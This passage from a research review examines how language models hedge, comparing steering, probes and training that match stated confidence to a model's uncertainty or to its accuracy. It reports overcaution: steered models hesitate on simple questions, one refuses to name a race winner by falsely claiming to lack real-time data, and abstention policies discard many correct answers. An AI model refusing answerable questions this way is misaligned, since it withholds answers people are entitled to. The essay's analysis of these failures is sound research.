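Orthogonality means that steering along one direction leaves the reading along the other unchanged. In the two-number example, (0.8, −0.6) is orthogonal to the steering direction (0.6, 0.8). The reading along (0.8, −0.6) is 1.0 for both the original activation (2, 1) and the steered activation (2.9, 2.2). In principle, a researcher can therefore change the confidence a model states without changing the signal that predicts its accuracy. Orthogonality also suggests that the stated confidence is not simply a readout of that signal.

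But orthogonal directions can still have correlated readings if activations that are high along one tend to be high along the other. Miao and Ungar checked for this by finding several directions for each signal. The strongest correlation between any combination of them was at most 0.40, and between 0.23 and 0.36 in most layers. The signals are therefore largely separate, though not completely unrelated.

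To make stated confidence match accuracy, the researchers used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question, then steered the model until its stated confidence was close to that target. On mathematics problems, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

The benefit of the steering step is unclear, because the probe has already produced the number that the model is steered to state. A program could show users the probe's estimate directly, but the paper doesn't report how well calibrated that estimate is. The steered figures are also averages of 50 statements per question, whereas a user would normally see one. Steering would be more useful if it changed the wording of an ordinary answer, but this experiment didn't test that.

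### Is the information present but unused?

Miao and Ungar conclude that models have the information they need to state their confidence faithfully but fail to use it when they generate text. Other work supports the claim that models have this information. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) bears more directly on faithful hedging because it also examines confidence derived from the model's probabilities. Activations just before the answer explained 58% of the variation in this derived confidence and 39% in stated confidence. The two predictions were largely independent, so stated confidence left out much of what the activations contained.

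Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, offer a possible reason. They showed Google's Gemma 3 27B its own answers to trivia questions and asked how confident it was. Steering the activation just after the answer changed the rating, but steering the one just before the answer, which determines the answer's first token, did not. When they replaced the activation just after the answer with one from a low-confidence answer, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.

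Stated confidence therefore seems to come mainly from an evaluation of the finished answer, not from the probabilities that produced it. A model could choose 1871 by a narrow margin and still give it a high confidence rating because it looks plausible. This would explain why stated confidence is only loosely related to how often the model would give the same answer again. But the study tested ratings given on request, for answers that contained no hedges, so spontaneous hedging may work differently.

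A successful probe doesn't prove that the model can use the information the probe detects. Kumaran and colleagues found that probes could read confidence and correctness even at places where steering had no effect. Probes may also learn features of one kind of question instead of a general signal. In *U-Space*, linear probes trained to detect errors had an average AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81 on new questions from the same benchmark, but only 0.62 to 0.66 on other benchmarks.

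Yona and colleagues point out that a model's weights determine its confidence, but calculating that confidence may require sampling. Activations contain useful information about uncertainty, but the evidence so far doesn't show that a single reading of them can replace sampling. A stronger test would be to train a probe to predict how often a model would repeat a particular answer, steer the model's wording to match that prediction, and check on new kinds of questions whether the model hedges on the answers it repeats less often.

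### What steering costs and who can use it

Steering can make a model's answers worse. When Miao and Ungar asked a model to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply, stronger steering of the rating made the solution less accurate. They avoided this by asking for the rating separately, which requires a second run of the model.

One proposed explanation for the problem is that reasoning disrupts the confidence signal. When a single prompt asked for a confidence rating and then a solution, the activation directions for accuracy and stated confidence were largely opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. However, the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had reasoned at all, so the result may reflect the wording of the request more than any effect of reasoning.

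Steering can also make a model express unwarranted doubt. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), a steered model called a question about the current Dalai Lama's birth year slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title. *U-Space* found that steering could make Qwen3.5, a 27-billion-parameter reasoning model, hesitate even on simple questions.

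Noisy uncertainty estimates cause similar errors. In one example from Ji and colleagues, Llama's samples all correctly named Auroras Encore as the winner of the 2013 Grand National but disagreed about details such as the jockey. Semantic entropy compares whole answers, so it was high, and the steered model said it could not name the winner because it lacked real-time data. Comparing only the claim about the horse, as faithfulness scores do, would have avoided the refusal.

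Stronger steering can damage the text. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) notes that conventional steering often makes output repetitive or incoherent. Yona and colleagues recommend testing such interventions on unrelated abilities, such as coding and creative writing. The main steering results here cover only question answering, and Ji and colleagues tested only answers about a sentence long.

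Steering requires access to a model's weights and control over the software that runs it. Someone who uses GPT-5 or Gemini through a website or a standard programming interface can't read or change the activations. The companies that run these models could, but outside researchers can't check whether results from open models apply to them. A direction found in one model can't be copied directly to an unrelated one, because each model learns its own internal representation. The right strength also varies, and Ji and colleagues capped it at 0.4 for Mistral and 4.0 for the larger Llama. A developer would therefore have to find and test the direction and strength again for each new model.

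## Should hedges follow the model's uncertainty or its accuracy?

Hedges that follow a model's uncertainty are often similar to hedges that follow its accuracy, because answers that a model repeats when asked again are more often right. The two differ when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer. A faithful model, whose hedges follow its uncertainty, states that answer firmly, while a model whose hedges follow accuracy should express doubt. Estimates of how common such errors are depend heavily on the definition, and the main evidence that calibrating for accuracy harms faithfulness is weak.

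### Why follow the model's own uncertainty?

In May 2026, Yona and colleagues argued for faithfulness on the grounds that models have a limited ability to recognize their own errors. Even a well-calibrated model may be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong, so developers who want few errors must have it decline many questions it would have answered correctly.

They illustrated the cost with 25,000 simulated answers, a quarter of them wrong. Each answer had a confidence score, and the AUROC was 0.71, so a randomly chosen right answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 71% of the time. Cutting errors from 25% to 5% by withholding low-scoring answers also discarded 52% of the correct ones. The table shows the equivalent counts for 1,000 questions.

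| Policy | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 750 | 250 | 0 |
| Decline below the cutoff | 360 | 50 | 590 |

The 5% error rate is a share of all questions. Of the 410 answers the model still gives, 12% are wrong. Based on the paper's score distributions, the model would have to withhold about 97% of its correct answers to get errors down to 5% of the answers it gives, though that figure depends on the shape of the distributions at the highest scores.

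Two-thirds of the 590 withheld answers are right. If the model gave them all with "probably", which people take to mean a probability of about 0.69, the hedge would roughly match their accuracy, and the user would get 390 more correct answers. Yona and colleagues call this benefit "reliable utility".

A better uncertainty signal reduces the loss of correct answers but doesn't eliminate it. They calculate that the same cut in errors discards about 28% of correct answers at an AUROC of 0.85, and that the loss falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more. They found no method that reaches 0.95 on questions that depend on knowledge. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, and GPT-4o-mini's confidence signals reached only 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. The same trade-off appears in published results on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most leading models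 answer nearly everything and make many errors, while the models with fewer errors decline far more questions.

These figures support hedging over declining to answer, but they don't show whether hedges should follow the model's uncertainty or its accuracy. Yona and colleagues adjusted the simulated scores to match how often the answers were right, so hedges based on those scores would follow both.

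Yona and colleagues argue that the model's own uncertainty is a more attainable target because a model doesn't have to check its answers against the world. A model that answers 1871 with a probability of 0.6 can hedge accordingly without knowing whether that answer has a 60% chance of being right. Users can also test a confident reply by asking again to see whether the answer changes. Yona and colleagues compare such a model to a doctor whom patients trust because the doctor separates firm diagnoses from hypotheses, not because the doctor knows everything.

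They also want models to use this uncertainty to decide when to search the web or use another tool. A model that can't tell when it is guessing will search for things it knows or fail to look up things it doesn't. But a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer would not be prompted to search by this uncertainty, so a signal trained on correctness would be more useful here if it could detect some of these errors.

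### The case for accuracy

Suppose a user asks when an engraver was born, and a model answers 1871 in all 20 samples. Suppose also that only 60% of the birth years it repeats this consistently for minor artists are correct. The reply that is faithful to the model's uncertainty is "She was born in 1871". But the user wants to know the year, not how consistently the model gives it, and adding "probably" would better prepare them for a possible error.

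Others built on the early attempts by Mielke, Lin and their colleagues to train models to match their hedges to their accuracy. In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024), Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur fine-tuned models on examples with added uncertainty phrases. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band and colleagues defined a longer text as calibrated if it helps readers make well-calibrated predictions about related questions.

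Fine-tuning on labeled examples has a weakness, because a model can learn to express confidence only as well as the labels estimate it. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, used reinforcement learning to avoid this. The model answers a question and then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, which a program converts to a value p between 0 and 1. The reward is

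log(p) if the answer is right, and log(1 − p) if it is wrong.

Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on questions like the one about the engraver. If it states a confidence of 0.9, its average reward is 0.6 × log(0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.1), or −0.98. If it states 0.6, the average is −0.67, the highest it can get. The best policy is therefore to state the true chance of being right, even though the program checks only whether each answer is correct.

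The training changes only the confidence figure, because the model writes its answer beforehand and the program treats that answer as fixed. The model therefore can't get a higher reward by changing its answers, as it can when the reward depends on agreement among samples. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the TriviaQA test questions stayed at 63%. The table compares several ways of getting a confidence figure from this model. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

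| Source of the confidence figure | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model before training | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Probability of the answer's text | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Probe trained on correctness | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Stated by the model after training | 0.02 | 0.86 |

Training on correctness produced the best signal, but it was only 0.04 better than sample agreement at separating right from wrong answers. The larger gap is in calibration, where agreement's values differ from the model's accuracy by 11 percentage points on average.

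The advantage may not hold on other kinds of questions. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested the trained model on two multiple-choice sets without further training. On medical exam questions, calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On commonsense questions, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but calibration error was 0.29, about the same as before training. They did not measure sample agreement on either set, so it might have matched or beaten the trained model.

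The method also worked on other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, although the remaining calibration error ranged from 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.15 for the smallest Qwen model. These results are all for numerical confidence scores. Hedge words trained with the same reward would probably do somewhat worse, because readers have to interpret a word like "probably" but not a score of 8 out of 10.

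### How often do models repeat a wrong answer?

Accuracy matters most as a separate target if consistent errors are common. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) counts an error as consistent only if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 more samples all mean the same thing. It samples at a temperature of 0.5, though, which makes answers agree more. If a model's choice comes down to one token, and it gives a wrong answer 90% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will give that answer about 99% of the time at 0.5. All 15 samples would then agree about 83% of the time, compared with 21% at a temperature of 1, so the same error could count as consistent at 0.5 but not at 1.

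In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower group of errors, those a model makes confidently on questions it can answer. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each question six times and kept, for each model, the questions it got right every time. They then asked these again with slightly different instructions. Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

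With realistic prompts, the models gave wrong answers to 4% to 5% of the TriviaQA questions they otherwise answer correctly, and to 7% to 11% of such questions in Natural Questions. Between 9% and 43% of these errors were high-certainty, depending on the model, dataset and certainty measure. Multiplying the two ranges suggests that models make confident errors on between 0.3% and 5% of the questions they otherwise answer correctly. By semantic entropy, the measure closest to sample agreement, 15% to 31% of the errors made by the versions trained as assistants were high-certainty.

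For these errors, a model's confidence depends on how a user phrases the question. It might answer "polar bear" every time under one prompt and "Arctic fox" every time under another, so a firm reply would be faithful in both cases. A faithful "I am confident" therefore means only that the model would give the same answer again if asked in much the same words. Estimating confidence from several phrasings could expose some of these errors. When confidence was measured by semantic entropy on Natural Questions, an average of at most 27% of the confident errors found with either of two kinds of prompt occurred with both. That was still more overlap than chance would produce, so some of the errors persist across prompts.

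These rates leave out questions on which a model has learned something false, such as a wrong birth year repeated throughout its training data. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same phenomenon, deliberately excluded such errors. The *HACK* results give only an upper limit on how common they are. The models gave no correct answer in six attempts to about 30% of the TriviaQA questions and 60% to 64% of the Natural Questions ones. Some of those questions would have drawn six versions of the same wrong answer, and others six different guesses.

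Post-training may make confident errors more common. Among errors on questions the model could otherwise answer correctly, about 20% had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 for Mistral 7B and at least 0.9 for its assistant version. An assistant whose hedges matched its uncertainty would state more of its errors without hedging than the base model would, because its answers vary less.

Repeated sampling can't expose errors that a model makes every time, but a signal trained on correctness may detect some of them. Simhi and colleagues compared ways of catching confident errors so that a model could decline to answer. Methods based on certainty did well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones. Probes trained to separate right from wrong answers did better, and a probe trained on extra examples of confident errors did best, though it still missed many of them.

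### Do the two goals conflict?

The two targets differ by the gap between the model's intrinsic confidence and its accuracy at that level of confidence. If 60% of a model's samples support an answer, and such answers are correct about 60% of the time, "probably" fits both targets. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, the average gap was 0.11. Readers often disagree by more than this about the probability a hedge conveys. On questions like these, choosing between the targets would seldom change the best hedge by more than one step on a scale of hedges. The gap could be much larger on harder questions, where models are more often wrong.

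In *MetaFaith*, however, Liu and colleagues report that leading methods of accuracy calibration harm faithfulness. They applied three of them to four models on four datasets, always with a request to hedge:

- **Temperature scaling** fits a single number that makes a model's confidence match its accuracy as closely as possible on a set of validation questions.
- **Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR)** estimates uncertainty from token probabilities, giving more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning.
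- **Fact-and-Reflection (FaR)** prompts a model to recall relevant facts and reflect on them before extracting its confidence.

The table gives cMFG, averaged over the four models.

| Dataset | No method | Temperature scaling | SAR | FaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| SciQ | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| UMWP (mathematics) | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| MMLU | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

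Temperature scaling raised the faithfulness score by an average of 0.02. The score rose in eight of the 16 model-dataset combinations, fell in five and did not change in three. The claim of harm therefore depends on the results for SAR and FaR.

The SAR and FaR scores are too low to be a plausible measure of hedging. All 16 SAR scores and seven of the FaR scores are below 0.2, roughly the lowest value possible when replies fill all ten confidence bins. SAR also has no obvious way to make a model's wording worse, because it only calculates a number from text the model has already written. It can lower the score only if that number replaces the model's sampled confidence in the formula.

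Liu and colleagues don't explain how SAR and FaR enter the score, but their test of other confidence measures on PopQA supports this reading. When they replaced sampled confidence with sequence probability and again asked the models to hedge, the three open models scored 0.09 to 0.11, almost the same as their SAR scores of 0.10 to 0.11. GPT-4o-Mini's scores differed, at 0.44 with sequence probability and 0.13 with SAR.

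Empty bins would produce scores in this range, as they probably did on HaluEval. If all the replies are flat statements and empty bins count as 0, the score is about 0.1 when the replacement confidence figures fall in the top bin, 0.18 when they fill the top two and 0.26 when they fill the top three. The SAR scores (0.10 to 0.17) fit one or two filled bins, and most of the FaR scores (0.17 to 0.29) fit two or three. Models tend to state high confidence, so FaR's confidence figures could easily be this concentrated. The low scores probably reflect replacement figures that cover a narrow range or use a different scale, and they are weak evidence of whether the hedges became less faithful.

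Liu and colleagues also excluded fine-tuning because it is hard to scale, so they did not test the methods most relevant to the question, which train a model's wording to match its accuracy. A fair test would train one model on correctness and another on its own samples, then score each on both targets.

They also compared cMFG with how well each model's sampled confidence predicted correctness. The correlations were weak to moderate, and they concluded that faithfulness and accuracy calibration are distinct. For all 16 models, cMFG tended to be higher on datasets where sampled confidence predicted correctness less well, as measured by the Brier score, and the relation was statistically significant for nine of them. Easy datasets could cause this apparent conflict, because they tend to produce both good Brier scores and the thin or empty bins that can pull cMFG down.

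More recent evidence suggests that the two goals are compatible. Across datasets, the average confidence behind a model's hedges tends to rise with its accuracy. Liu and Cohan infer that a model could use a task's difficulty as a stand-in for its own confidence and so meet both goals, contrary to the earlier finding in *MetaFaith*. The correlation supports hedging more on obscure trivia than on school science, but it doesn't show that a model could tell which of two trivia answers needs the stronger hedge. It was also weak for two of the newest models (0.26 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro).

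Training for both targets at once has also worked on a small scale, in reinforcement learning tests by Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026).

When a model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy, it can express both. For example, it could say "I keep coming up with 1871, but I'm often wrong about minor artists" to show that its answer is stable but that it is unreliable on the subject. To do this, the model would need to have learned how often it is wrong about minor artists, which it can't work out from its samples alone.

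### Objections to faithfulness

One objection is that users prefer decisive answers, and that constant hedging looks incompetent and slows people down. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal covers factual claims, not creative work, where invention is welcome. In longer replies, a model can also flag one date or line of code as uncertain without hedging the rest.

This reply addresses the annoyance but not the incentive, because a reward model can penalize hedges heavily whether they follow uncertainty or accuracy. The objection may even be stronger against accuracy, because an overconfident model would then have to hedge some answers that it gives every time. It could state those answers plainly if its hedges followed its uncertainty.

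Critics could also argue that it is a mistake to settle for the model's own uncertainty, because better probes will eventually find the truth inside a model. Yona and colleagues support research on such probes but doubt that one internal representation of truth covers the vast number of obscure facts. They point out that truth probes generalize poorly, and that training models to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules did not teach them to report factual errors. Confidence signals are already available. They also note that reasoning models have become better at expressing confidence while making more factual errors, which suggests that expressing confidence and getting facts right are separate abilities.

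Results on accuracy partly support this doubt. In *Rewarding Doubt*, the probe trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.82 on that dataset but only 0.54 on commonsense questions and 0.55 on medical ones, close to chance. The probes in *HACK* transferred well between prompts, losing less than five percentage points, but that test used only one kind of question.

The number of errors that better methods can correct also depends on what a model has learned. Simhi and colleagues steered models towards truthful answers and corrected 13% to 21% of the TriviaQA errors that the models made despite knowing the answer. On questions the models had never answered correctly, steering fixed only 5% to 7% of errors. Better access to a model's internals may therefore reduce errors on facts it has learned, but for facts it hasn't learned, a probe could at most indicate that the answer is missing.

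Yona and colleagues also address the worry that work on hedging will divert effort from making models more knowledgeable. They think the two kinds of work complement each other and want both to continue.
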